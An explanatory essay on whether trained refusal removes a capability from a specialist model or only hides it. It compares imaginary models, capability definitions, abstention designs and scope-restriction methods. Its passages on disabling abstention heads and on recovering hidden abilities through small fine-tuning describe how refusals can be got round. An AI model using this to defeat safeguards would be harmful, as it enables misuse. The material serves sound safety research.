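# Whether abstention removes a capability or only hides it in specialist models

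## What a specialist model is and how it comes to abstain

A specialist model is a machine-learning model built for a fixed, limited set of tasks, such as reading postcodes off envelopes or totalling invoices. Its scope is the set of inputs and tasks it is meant to handle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "narrow AI" for models that do one task or a few very similar ones, such as chess programs and classifiers of animal species. It contrasts these with general-purpose AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots. Many specialist models can also decline inputs outside their scope, which is called abstention. A model can abstain by giving a reject signal, choosing a class reserved for "none of the above", or refusing in words.

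A user cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the model could have done the task. That ability depends a good deal on how the developers made the model.

### Weights, training data and scope

A neural network turns numbers representing an input into numbers representing an output by passing them through layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are the network's weights. A small network has thousands of them and a large language model has billions. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on an example, measuring the error in the output, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this with the next example. What the network can do after training depends on the resulting weights.

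The training distribution is the population from which the training examples come, including how often each kind of example occurs. An out-of-distribution input is one that this population would almost never produce. Developers decide a model's scope, which can differ from its training distribution. For example, an invoice for 4,000 bolts may be within an invoice model's scope but outside its training distribution if no training example had a quantity above 999. Developers can also deliberately include out-of-scope requests in the training data, paired with refusals for the model to learn.

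Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a new and usually much smaller set of examples, adjusting its existing weights. A general language model gets those weights from pre-training, a long first stage in which it learns patterns from a very large and varied body of text.

### Three routes to a specialist

A developer can start with random weights and train only on data from within the scope. Where the task follows exact rules, a short program can generate the data, which is usually called procedurally generated data. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trains small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on generated sums such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The supply of such examples is practically endless, the answers are correct by construction, and the developer can state exactly what the data contained. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language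 Models* (2026) reports that a fairly small transformer trained on worked arithmetic can outperform larger models on the same kind of problem.

Generated data alone is not always enough. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained networks of roughly 50 to 70 million weights to do arithmetic in written-out steps. Networks with almost no prior training on ordinary text scored 2% or less, while the best of those first trained on Wikipedia text for 20,000 steps reached 36%. Ordinary text therefore helped a great deal, but the arithmetic stage in this comparison lasted only 5,000 steps, and longer training on arithmetic might have worked instead. This matters here because a specialist first trained on Wikipedia has learned from material outside its scope.

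The second route is to fine-tune a general model on the wanted task. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes the resulting model as having a "narrowed operational envelope", meaning that it is more reliable within the target task and possibly weaker on inputs far from it. "Weaker" here refers to performance, and a model can perform worse at something without having lost the capability.

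Developers can also make a specialist from a general model by pruning or distillation. Pruning deletes units or other components, ideally those that matter least to the wanted task, and a little more training then repairs the damage. Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The student can be much smaller than the teacher and may never have had any other training. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) states that fine-tuning preserves the base model's internal representations, while distillation carries over the mapping from inputs to outputs and leaves the student with different representations.

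Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, compared three ways to make a small model that predicts Python code. They pruned a language model with one billion weights, distilled new models from one with eight billion, and trained others from scratch. For a given model size and level of performance, pruning needed the least data, a result they call tentative. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment does not show what other capabilities remain in them.

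### Why developers want abstention

One reason to have a model abstain is reliability. A network that cannot abstain produces an output for every input, so a postcode reader will return digits for a photograph of a cat. Language models have the same problem, but it is harder to spot because their false statements, called hallucinations, are fluent. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, presents abstention chiefly as a remedy for hallucination and unsafe answers.

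Cost is another reason to use specialist models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, argues that much of the work in automated systems consists of a few specialised tasks repeated with little variation, and that small models can do this work at lower cost. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) describes a small maritime model, trained on data generated by larger models, that cut an estimated yearly cost from $2.19 million to $8,400. Its accuracy was 75%, so a way to withhold doubtful answers would be useful. In a common arrangement called a cascade, a cheap model answers what it can and passes the rest to an expensive one. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) proposes letting the cheap model abstain for the whole cascade, which avoids paying for a second call on queries that the expensive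 model would also have declined.

Developers may also want to limit what people can use a model for. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, give the example of shopping assistants that offer programming advice. Michaud and colleagues also see a possible safety benefit, since narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities than general ones.

Whether it is enough for a model to decline depends on the motive. A company that wants fewer wrong totals or a smaller bill needs only a model that declines, even if it could have written the poem. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of people's hands, and the weights may be copied or trained further, it matters a great deal whether the model still has that ability.

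### Model S and Model G

Two imaginary models answer questions about invoices. A typical question is the total price of 14 boxes at 3.25 euros each and 6 lamps at 18.40 euros each, plus 20% tax. Both models return 187.08 euros. They respond to anything else, such as a request for a poem or the capital of Portugal, with the fixed sentence "I cannot answer that."

Model S starts from random weights. A program generates its training data by drawing quantities, prices and tax rates at random, inserting them into a few dozen sentence patterns and calculating the totals. The program also adds out-of-scope requests, each paired with the fixed refusal. The training data may therefore contain the question about Portugal, but nothing in it connects Portugal with Lisbon.

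Model G starts as a general language model whose pre-training text mentioned Lisbon many thousands of times. Its developers then fine-tune it on the same invoices and the same refusals.

| | Model S | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | those of a general language model |
| Data before specialisation | none | a very large, varied body of text |
| Specialist training data | generated invoices and refusals | generated invoices and refusals |
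| Output in scope | the correct total | the correct total |
| Output out of scope | "I cannot answer that." | "I cannot answer that." |

Some real models closely resemble Model G. Yunis and colleagues fine-tuned general models on in-scope tasks with their proper answers and out-of-scope tasks with a single fixed refusal, using at most 2,048 examples of each. These models refused less reliably than Model G. In one experiment with a seven-billion-weight model, whose scope included tasks such as summarising and judging sentiment, the fine-tuned model refused 95% of out-of-scope requests of the kinds in its training data but only 28% of requests of other kinds. Other methods in the study refused unfamiliar out-of-scope requests more reliably, though they tended to refuse more legitimate requests too. *Steering to Say No* (2026) extends configurable refusal of out-of-scope queries to models that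 take images as well as text. In the imaginary pair, the developers have solved the problem of unreliable refusal, so no ordinary use would distinguish the two models.

A newer, related model shows that a specialist can contain an intact general model. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) taught a small general model to do exact arithmetic of any length by training an adapter, a set of extra weights amounting to 1.2% of the model, while the original weights stayed frozen. Multiplying the adapter's contribution by zero restores the original model, bit for bit, but the specialist's arithmetic output would not reveal that the general model is still there. Sketchpad is not built to abstain, however, and fine-tuning that changes the original weights can't be undone this way.

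### Ignorance, rules and plain failure

A model may fail to give a correct answer for very different reasons. Wen and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer a query, and they group the reasons for it under the query itself, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. A model could not have learned who wrote *Starlight Reverie* because the novel is invented. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock falls under human values.

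In Wen and colleagues' formal version, a system scores a query for answerability, its own draft answer for confidence, and both for agreement with human values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It abstains completely if any score is 0. These scores don't easily explain why Model G declines to name Portugal's capital. The question is clear and harmless, and an earlier version of G would have answered it with confidence. Model G declines because its developers decided that geography was outside its scope.

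*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. Abstaining from ignorance falls under its "Skills" category, which covers a model that lacks the ability, for instance to work out a difficult expression. Abstaining by rule falls under "Chain of Command", which covers a model whose developer has forbidden the task in a standing instruction. "Cannot" and "should not" may both apply, as when someone asks for an obscene picture from a model that cannot draw.

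Model S refuses because its training examples paired such requests with a fixed sentence. It also lacks the fact about Lisbon, but that does not trigger the refusal. Model G learned to refuse in the same way, although it has the fact.

The wording of a refusal does not help distinguish Model S from Model G. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals by the language model GPT-4o that stated no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Von Recum and colleagues' scheme would not distinguish the models either, because it categorizes refusals by the developer's instruction, the request and the reply, which are the same for both.

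A model can also fail without abstaining, by giving a wrong answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether language models abstain when they should, counts "I don't know" and expressions of serious doubt as abstention, but not a direct answer without caveats. Kasliwal's small networks scored 0% on four-digit numbers, a length absent from their training data. They lacked the ability but did not refuse. Strong models also fail this way, but much less often. Mohsenvand gave 220 long sums and products to GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI. It got 217 right, and its three wrong answers had the same form as the correct ones. Anyone who checks such answers can see that they are wrong, whereas a refusal leaves no answer to check.

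The way the developers made the two models suggests that Model S cannot do what it declines and that Model G can but does not, though either inference could be wrong. Fine-tuning can damage abilities well outside its target. An early version of Mohsenvand's arithmetic adapter, for example, lowered the base model's accuracy at following instructions by 16.4 percentage points. Model G may therefore have lost some of the abilities it declines to use. Model S refuses the bare question "What is 14 times 3.25?", which is not an invoice, but it must somehow get that product right every time it totals the boxes.

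## What counts as having, hiding or lacking a capability

Whether Model S can multiply depends on what "can" means. Four definitions of a capability are worth comparing, because they disagree about Models S and G. A model has a capability if:

- it does the task when asked;
- it would succeed at the task if it tried;
- a simple readout of its internal activity gives the right answer;
- a small amount of further training makes it do the task.

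### Doing the task when asked

The simplest definition is based only on behaviour, measured over more than one request. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a model's stable performance over groups of similar test items, since a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers. A single success may also be luck. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. It will occasionally print the right answer to any question, but it has hardly any capabilities.

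By this definition, Models S and G both lack geography, and Model S cannot multiply two bare numbers. The definition does not show what other people could get Model G's weights to do.

Harding and Sharadin also describe a looser version, which they think most machine-learning practitioners use. A model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under some set of background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt. Under this version, Model S can multiply if untaxed invoices are within its scope, because it then answers 45.50 when asked for the untaxed total of 14 boxes at 3.25 euros each. Model G might name Lisbon in response to some odd prompt that nobody has tried, and no list of failed prompts can rule that out.

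The looser version needs a limit on effort. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives many strings of words some probability above zero, however small, so they count only what a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Another weakness is that a model can reliably give right answers without doing the task. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, which the model answers correctly without doing any addition.

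### Succeeding if it tried

To deal with such coincidences, Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". An output is an attempt at a task if the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. Trying in this sense does not imply that the model wants anything.

One proposed test of whether a model is attempting a task is whether its output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when only the wording changes. If a model answers 57 to "23 + 34", it should also answer 57 to "the sum of 23 and 34", but 58 to "24 + 34". A model instructed to output 57 fails because it also answers 57 to "24 + 34". The evaluator discards every output that is not an attempt and counts the successes among the rest.

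This works well for a model that refuses some of the time. Many developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks but mostly doesn't change how often it succeeds when it does attempt them.

Model G answers every geography question with the same fixed sentence, so by the behavioural test it never tries, and the evaluator has to discard all of those answers. The statement "it succeeds when it tries", read as an ordinary if-then statement, is true of any model that never tries, including Model S. If it is a claim about what would have happened, someone must explain what it would mean for Model S to try to name a capital, and it is hard to see what could settle that.

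Harding and Sharadin raise a similar problem. They imagine training that stops a model from ever attempting hate speech, whatever the prompt. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of that model, even though the training seems to have removed the ability. They are unsure whether that sentence has a definite truth value. One repair they mention is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model gives it a reasonable probability. But a model that always refuses gives such actions almost no probability, so Model G would lack the capability in geography, just as Model S does.

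### Masked dispositions

Philosophers have met this difficulty with ordinary objects. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile thing tends to break when struck. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis rejected the obvious analysis, that a thing is fragile if it would break if struck, as "simple indeed – but false".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the usual counterexamples to defining a disposition by what an object would do if tested. A fragile glass packed in foam would not break if struck, yet it still seems fragile, because the foam prevents the breaking without altering the glass. Philosophers call the foam a mask. In another example, a device senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is dead until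 then. In a third, a styrofoam dish is not fragile but would still end up in pieces if struck, because a man who hates the sound of styrofoam would tear it apart.

A hidden capability is like the fragility of the packed glass. The weights support the ability, but something else keeps it from showing in ordinary behaviour. The instruction to output 57 leads the model to give a correct sum without adding, much as the man breaks a dish that isn't fragile. Fine-tuning a model to test for an ability can work like the device on the wire, since enough training data will give the model that ability.

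The comparison with foam fits a model with a separate output filter better than it fits Model G, whose refusal is in its own weights. Many commercial systems use such filters. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability, although the model and filter together lack it. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can mask its own disposition. Choi, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another inner property that would make it lose that microstructure if struck. He argues that this object is not fragile, but several philosophers reject the argument. If he is right, and if his argument also applies to masks, Model G cannot name capitals while its refusal training is in place.

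Whether abstention removes a capability or only hides it matters little to a developer worried about misuse. Anyone who has the weights can change them, so the risk of misuse depends on how much change it takes before Model G answers "Lisbon".

### Reading the answer from a layer

The definition in Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looks inside the network. Each input *x* has a part that identifies the task and a part, *x*<sub>d</sub>, that holds the data. Let *f* be the function that gives the correct answer. A model *M* has the capability over a set of inputs if, for every *x* in the set, there is some layer *l* where

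Read<sub>*l*</sub>(*M*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*<sub>d</sub>).

"Read" stands for a linear readout, a single added layer that computes an answer using only weighted sums of the activations (the numbers a layer passes on). Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and do not expect every capability of a real model to meet it perfectly.

The definition includes the set of inputs because a system can have a capability on some inputs and lack it on others. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds numbers from 0 to 255, gives 200 for 100 + 100. For 200 + 100, a typical adder gives 44, because 300 does not fit into eight bits and the circuit drops 256. Nothing about the 44 shows that it is wrong. "This circuit can add" is therefore true only for a stated range of numbers. Similarly, Model S may be able to multiply only up to the largest quantities in its training data, and a test on small orders would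 not reveal that limit.

This definition can separate the two models. Suppose that Model G's middle layers still represent the capital of whatever country the question mentions, and that only the later layers turn this into a refusal. A readout from the middle layers would give "Lisbon", so Model G has the capability. Model S has no comparable representation to read, so it lacks the capability. Jain and colleagues found something like Model G's case in small models, where fine-tuning usually left the original capability in place under a thin "wrapper".

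A model may be unable to use an answer that can be read from its internal states. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that language models consistently hold more factual knowledge than they express. In the extreme case, a model had perfect knowledge of an answer by the study's measure but was very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling. It seems fair to call such knowledge hidden if a small change would connect it to the output. If no later layer can use it, the model still contains the answer, but it is a stretch to say that the model can answer the question.

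The readout may also perform the task itself. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the final linear layer of a transformer and left every other weight at its random starting value. Accuracy on new examples was 92.3% for deciding whether a string of brackets balances, the same as for a fully trained network of that size, but 0.4% for adding whole numbers that wrap round to 0 at 199, no better than guessing. Jain and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it requires a correct answer for every input, but anyone who relaxes it to fit real models needs a control, such as the same readout from an untrained network.

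The opposite problem arises when a model has the parts of a skill but never combines them. Suppose someone asks Model S what 100 euros will be worth after three years at 5% interest. The answer is 100 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05, or 115.76 euros. Model S can already multiply by 1.05, which is the same operation as adding 5% tax, but nothing in its training required it to do so three times in a row. If no layer computes 115.76, a readout will not find it, and Model S counts as lacking the capability. That is correct but incomplete, because a network that cannot multiply at all would get the same classification.

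### The cost of reaching the task

Under the remaining definition, a model has a capability if a little data, computing or information is enough to bring its performance on the task up to a stated standard. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which take few bits of information to bring out in training, from absent ones, which take many. The paper's measure of those bits is excess description length.

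Eliciting a capability that a model already has can take very little training. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a single training example is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of a performance gap. Donoway and colleagues explain why so little training can be enough. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might correctly reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One training example shows the model which kind of reply the user wants, and doesn't have to teach it to add.

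A tester could apply this to Models S and G by fine-tuning both on the capitals of France, Spain and a few other countries, but not Portugal. If Model G then answers "Lisbon", it almost certainly had the fact already, because the new data did not contain it. Model S may also stop refusing, and might answer "Paris" to everything, but it cannot produce "Lisbon" except by luck until someone adds Lisbon to the data. The capability is hidden in Model G and absent from Model S. The test is less clear-cut for arithmetic, because a model can learn a general rule from examples and apply it to sums it has never seen.

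Judging a capability by how much it takes to recover it also gives a more sensible result for compound interest. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs, cut the information that a later task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Model S would therefore probably need less information to learn compound interest than a network that cannot multiply, because its multiplication is only hidden, although the three-step calculation is absent. Li and Liu make a related distinction between answers a model already produces occasionally, which training can make more frequent, and answers it can reach only through a series of unlikely steps. They argue that the latter need something more, such as a search through partial solutions or feedback on each step.

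An untrained network is the hardest case for this definition. Given enough data, it could learn almost any task, so it would have almost every capability unless the definition limited how much training is allowed. In a sense, it may even contain the skill already. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took a large image network with random weights and never changed them. Their algorithm scored each connection, kept only the highest-scoring connections in each layer and adjusted the scores using labelled photographs. The remaining connections classified images as accurately as a smaller network trained in the usual way.

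Finding those connections, however, meant choosing which half of a million to keep. That amounts to nearly a million yes-or-no decisions, guided by the labelled photographs. A definition that takes this selection into account can treat the untrained network as lacking the skill.

Some skills are much easier than others to draw out of an untrained network. Zhong and Andreas trained only the layers that turn symbols into numbers and back, and left the layers in between random. The network scored 100% on four tasks, including the addition of ten-digit numbers, and they conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present before training. But when a smaller network of this kind had to memorise arbitrary pairings, it learned about 5% of them, compared with 80% for a fully trained one, and stored much less per trainable weight. So if a model can add after a little retraining, that may not mean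 it had ever learned to add before. If it can name the capital of Portugal after a little retraining, that is much stronger evidence that it had already learned the fact.

### When a capability counts as removed

Suppose that Model G could translate French before its developers turned it into an invoice specialist, and that they now want to erase this ability. A capability is removed if the model once had it and restoring it takes about as much training as learning it from scratch. The developers can estimate how much training learning from scratch takes by using a never-trained control, here a comparable model whose training text contained no French. The figures below are invented.

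| Model | Learned French in the past | Examples needed to reach the target score | French is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | yes | 20 | hidden |
| Model G after weak erasure | yes | 5,000 | partly removed |
| Model G after thorough erasure | yes | 48,000 | removed |
| Never-trained control | no | 50,000 | absent |

With 1,000 training examples, none of the last three models can be made useful for translation. With 10,000, the weakly erased model can. It needs 5,000, which the control shows is only a tenth of what learning French from nothing would take, so a good deal of the old ability must have survived. The thoroughly erased model and the control differ mainly in their history, and measuring how many examples each needs before it can translate would barely distinguish them.

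A removed capability can still be easy to train into a model. If the control needed only 200 examples to learn a simpler task, a model with that task completely erased would also need only 200. A developer who wants to prevent people from getting an ability therefore has to consider how many examples it takes to learn, as well as how the model compares with the control.

The effort needed to recover a capability also depends on the method. Donoway and colleagues show that different training algorithms can give different values for the same model and data, and they advise using the same algorithm in comparisons. According to Li and Liu, what a model can reach also depends on how users sample its outputs, how they judge them and how much computing power they have. Any measured recovery effort is therefore an upper limit, because another method may need less. One recovery with little effort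 is enough to show that a capability was hidden, provided the control takes a lot of effort to train. High recovery effort is weaker evidence that the capability was removed, because the testers may have used a poor method.

### Whether a matter of degree is good enough

Some readers will object that answering with a number of examples changes the subject, because whether the model can translate French sounds like a yes-or-no question. The objection is stronger if, like Harding and Sharadin, we treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, because the fine-tuned model's success then directly shows only what the original could become.

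One reply is that ordinary dispositions also come in degrees, as when a wine glass is more fragile than a mug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Manley and Wasserman that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is struck, where context helps set the proportion. The proposal has difficulties, such as how to compare proportions of infinitely many cases, but people can call glasses fragile without resolving them. Similarly, a developer can state a budget, a target score and a control, and then give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin accept that if a model needs very little fine-tuning to do a task, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability, and they suggest that the amount of computing required might measure how hard the ability is to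 bring out.

The reply is convincing when the numbers of examples needed are far apart, as with 20 and 50,000. It is less convincing for the weakly erased model. Two people could agree that this model needs 5,000 examples and still disagree about whether it "can" translate French, and a more precise measurement would not resolve their disagreement. They could still agree on whether to release the model if they knew how many examples a likely misuser could collect.

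## Where abstention sits in a model and what is left when it is taken off

How much effort it takes to get Model G to answer "Lisbon" depends partly on which part of the model produces the refusal. Some models have a separate component for refusing, which an engineer can simply delete. In others, the same weights produce both the answers and the refusals.

### A predictor and a selector

Selective prediction is the study of models that may decline to answer. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) describes such a model as a pair of functions. The predictor *f* gives an answer for every input *x*, and the selector *g* gives either 1 or 0. The model returns *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = 1 and "don't know" if *g*(*x*) = 0.

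Researchers judge the pair by two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers:

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)],

where E stands for the average over the inputs the model receives. Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers:

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)].

Here *y* is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss, which might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose an invoice model receives 1,000 requests, declines 200 of them, and gets 8 of the other 800 wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 8/800, or 1%.

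The 200 declined requests have no effect on the risk, because the formula multiplies the loss on each of them by zero. The predictor could compute correct answers or random letters for all 200, and the risk would still be 1%. Any two predictors that agree wherever *g* = 1 have the same selective risk. Minimising this risk therefore gives no reason either to remove an out-of-scope ability or to preserve it.

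Any change to such an ability is then a side effect. The same weights compute *f* for every input, so an adjustment that improves invoice totals may or may not also damage the model's French.

Geifman and El-Yaniv describe an exam with ten questions, one on each topic of a course, from which students must choose five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob's mother makes him study all ten. The example is meant to show why it helps to train for the questions one will answer. It also resembles the case of Models S and G, because an examiner who sees five equally good answers from each student cannot tell that Bob knew the other topics.

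### A threshold on confidence

The simplest selector is a threshold applied to a finished classifier. The classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The model answers only if the largest of these numbers reaches the threshold, a method that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls softmax response.

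The threshold is a single number outside the network, and deleting it leaves the predictor unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv's results can be used to estimate how accurate the withheld answers are. They applied softmax response to a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Its error rate was 6.79% when it answered everything and 0.42% when it answered only the 70% of images on which it was most confident. Out of 100 images, about 0.3 errors fall among the 70 it answers and 6.5 among the 30 it declines. The network is therefore right on about 78% of the images it declines, compared with 10% for random guessing.

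Those images are difficult but within scope. Removing the threshold has a different result when the input is the wrong kind of image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and then gave it other pictures. Its average confidence in its chosen digit was 91% for random noise and 92% for printed letters. Confidence on real digits tended to be higher, so a threshold could catch many of the other pictures, but without one the network labels a letter such as B as a digit with high confidence.

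A network with ten outputs, one for each digit, can only name digits. Changing its abstention threshold won't make it name a letter. Someone would have to add outputs for letters and train them on labelled examples.

That training may be short. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber report in *Transfer Learning for Latin and Chinese Characters with Deep Neural Networks* that networks trained on digits can recognise capital letters "with minimal retraining". They perform as well as networks trained fully on letters and take much less time to train. The layers that detect strokes and curves in digits are evidently useful for letters too, so a digit network that cannot name a letter already has much of what it needs to learn how.

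### A separate abstention head

SelectiveNet builds the selector into the network. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes it as the first work to deliberately change the architecture for selective classification. A trunk of shared layers feeds three heads. The prediction head computes *f*. The abstention head ends in a single unit with an output between 0 and 1, and the model answers if that output is above 0.5. An auxiliary head, used only during training, learns the same task as the prediction head but has to answer every training example.

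In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, training minimised

½ [selective risk + 32 · max(0, *c* − coverage)²] + ½ [average loss of the auxiliary head],

where *c* is the coverage the developer wants. The squared term is a penalty for answering too few inputs. Without it, the network could achieve a low risk by declining almost everything.

The auxiliary head's loss is an ordinary average over all the training examples and does not include *g*. Geifman and El-Yaniv consider this head essential. They write that without it, the network concentrates on a fraction of the examples before it has learned accurate low-level features, and then overfits to the wrong examples. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the head as a protection against overfitting. The prediction head can specialise, but only because the trunk it shares with the auxiliary head learns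 from all the examples.

An engineer can disable SelectiveNet's abstention head by lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0, so that the model answers every input. Adjusting the threshold is a normal part of using SelectiveNet, because the share of new inputs it answers tends to miss the target. A version trained to answer 75% of the ten-category photographs answered 80.17% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct such gaps by using unlabelled images to choose a new threshold.

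The predictions this exposes may be poor. During training, *g* ranges from 0 to 1, and an example with *g* = 0.02 counts only a fiftieth as much towards the prediction head's loss as one with *g* = 1. The auxiliary head is probably a better source of withheld answers, if the developers left it in the file, because its training weighted every example equally. If they deleted it, the file still contains the trunk it helped to train.

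This design preserves an ability only where the developers had correct answers to train on. During training, even the photographs that SelectiveNet declined had labels such as "cat". Model S's out-of-scope requests were paired only with refusals, so an auxiliary head could not have learned the names of capital cities from them.

### A reserved class and training on outliers

A classifier can also have an extra class for everything out of scope. A postcode reader would then have eleven outputs, ten for digits and one for "not a digit". Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal classifier of this kind computes. Write *p*(in | *x*) for the probability that the input is in scope. For each ordinary class *y*,

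*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, in) · *p*(in | *x*),

and the reserved class gets the remainder, 1 − *p*(in | *x*). The formula splits the decision into "is this a digit?" and "if so, which digit?", much like *g* and *f*.

Suppose the digit reader gives a picture of the letter B a 98% chance of being "not a digit", 1.5% of being an 8 and 0.5% of being a 3. If someone deletes the "not a digit" output, softmax rescales the other figures to 75% and 25%, and the model returns an 8. Training had very little to do with that choice, because the usual loss for an out-of-scope example depends on the probability given to the reserved class, here 98%, and not on how the digits share the other 2%. Like selective risk, this objective does not constrain the withheld answer.

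Outlier exposure constrains what a classifier outputs on inputs outside its classes. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned classifiers on ordinary examples and outliers together. The loss rewarded the correct class on ordinary examples and equal probabilities for all classes on outliers, which came from a large and varied collection of other images or text. A digit classifier trained like this should give each digit about 10% when the picture shows a letter, so a confidence threshold can easily detect the letter. In one test on photographs, with the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% before the extra training to 9.5% after it. Detection also improved on outliers unlike those used in training. A classifier of house numbers, exposed to photographs of natural scenes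 and objects, became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs.

Disabling the threshold of such a model exposes a nearly even spread of probabilities, with some of the old preference possibly left in it. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the ideal output for *K* classes is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(in | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, in) + (1 − *p*(in | *x*)) / *K*.

For the letter B, with the same figures as before, the formula gives 11.3% for an 8, 10.3% for a 3 and 9.8% for every other digit. The model is much less confident, but its first choice is still 8. A real network only approximates this formula, so differences this small may be noise.

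Outlier exposure therefore changes the answer as well as hiding it, but its loss directly constrains only the output, not the trunk. The trunk must still represent letters well enough to tell them from digits, and the last layer can produce equal probabilities even from a detailed representation.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a separate yes-or-no output for "in scope", which shared its earlier layers with an ordinary classifier. When trained in the same way, all these methods detected out-of-scope images about equally well. Good detection is therefore possible either with a component that can be removed without changing the classifier's outputs or with training that alters those outputs.

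### Refusals in a language model's own words

A digit classifier can only output digits, so it cannot name the capital of Portugal no matter what an engineer disables. But a language model's output layer gives a probability to every word or part of a word in its vocabulary, including the parts of "Lisbon", so disabling a refusal may expose a genuine answer.

A language model that refuses in words has no separate *f* and *g*. Training Model G to refuse constrains its replies, but it doesn't require the weights to stop representing Lisbon.

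Yunis and colleagues compared fine-tuning on refusals with several other ways of restricting a language model to a scope, usually training on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject. The methods were:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before each request, telling the model to answer only certain kinds of request;
- supervised fine-tuning on proper answers and fixed refusals, as with Model G;
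- preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the answer over the refusal in scope, and the refusal over the answer out of scope;
- circuit breakers, which alter the model's internal representations of out-of-scope requests;
- supervised fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers;
- a probe, here a small classifier that takes the activations of an unchanged language model and decides whether to accept the request.

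The table gives results for the seven-billion-weight model whose fine-tuned version refused only 28% of "unfamiliar" requests, meaning out-of-scope requests of kinds that did not appear in training. That figure is for the language scope, which included tasks such as summarising. The maths scope consisted of word problems and working out what a described function returns.

| Method | Unfamiliar requests refused, language scope | In-scope requests refused, language scope | Unfamiliar requests refused, maths scope | In-scope requests refused, maths scope |
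|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 42% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| Preference training | 54% | 1% | 78% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 79% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54% | 7% | 64% | 26% |
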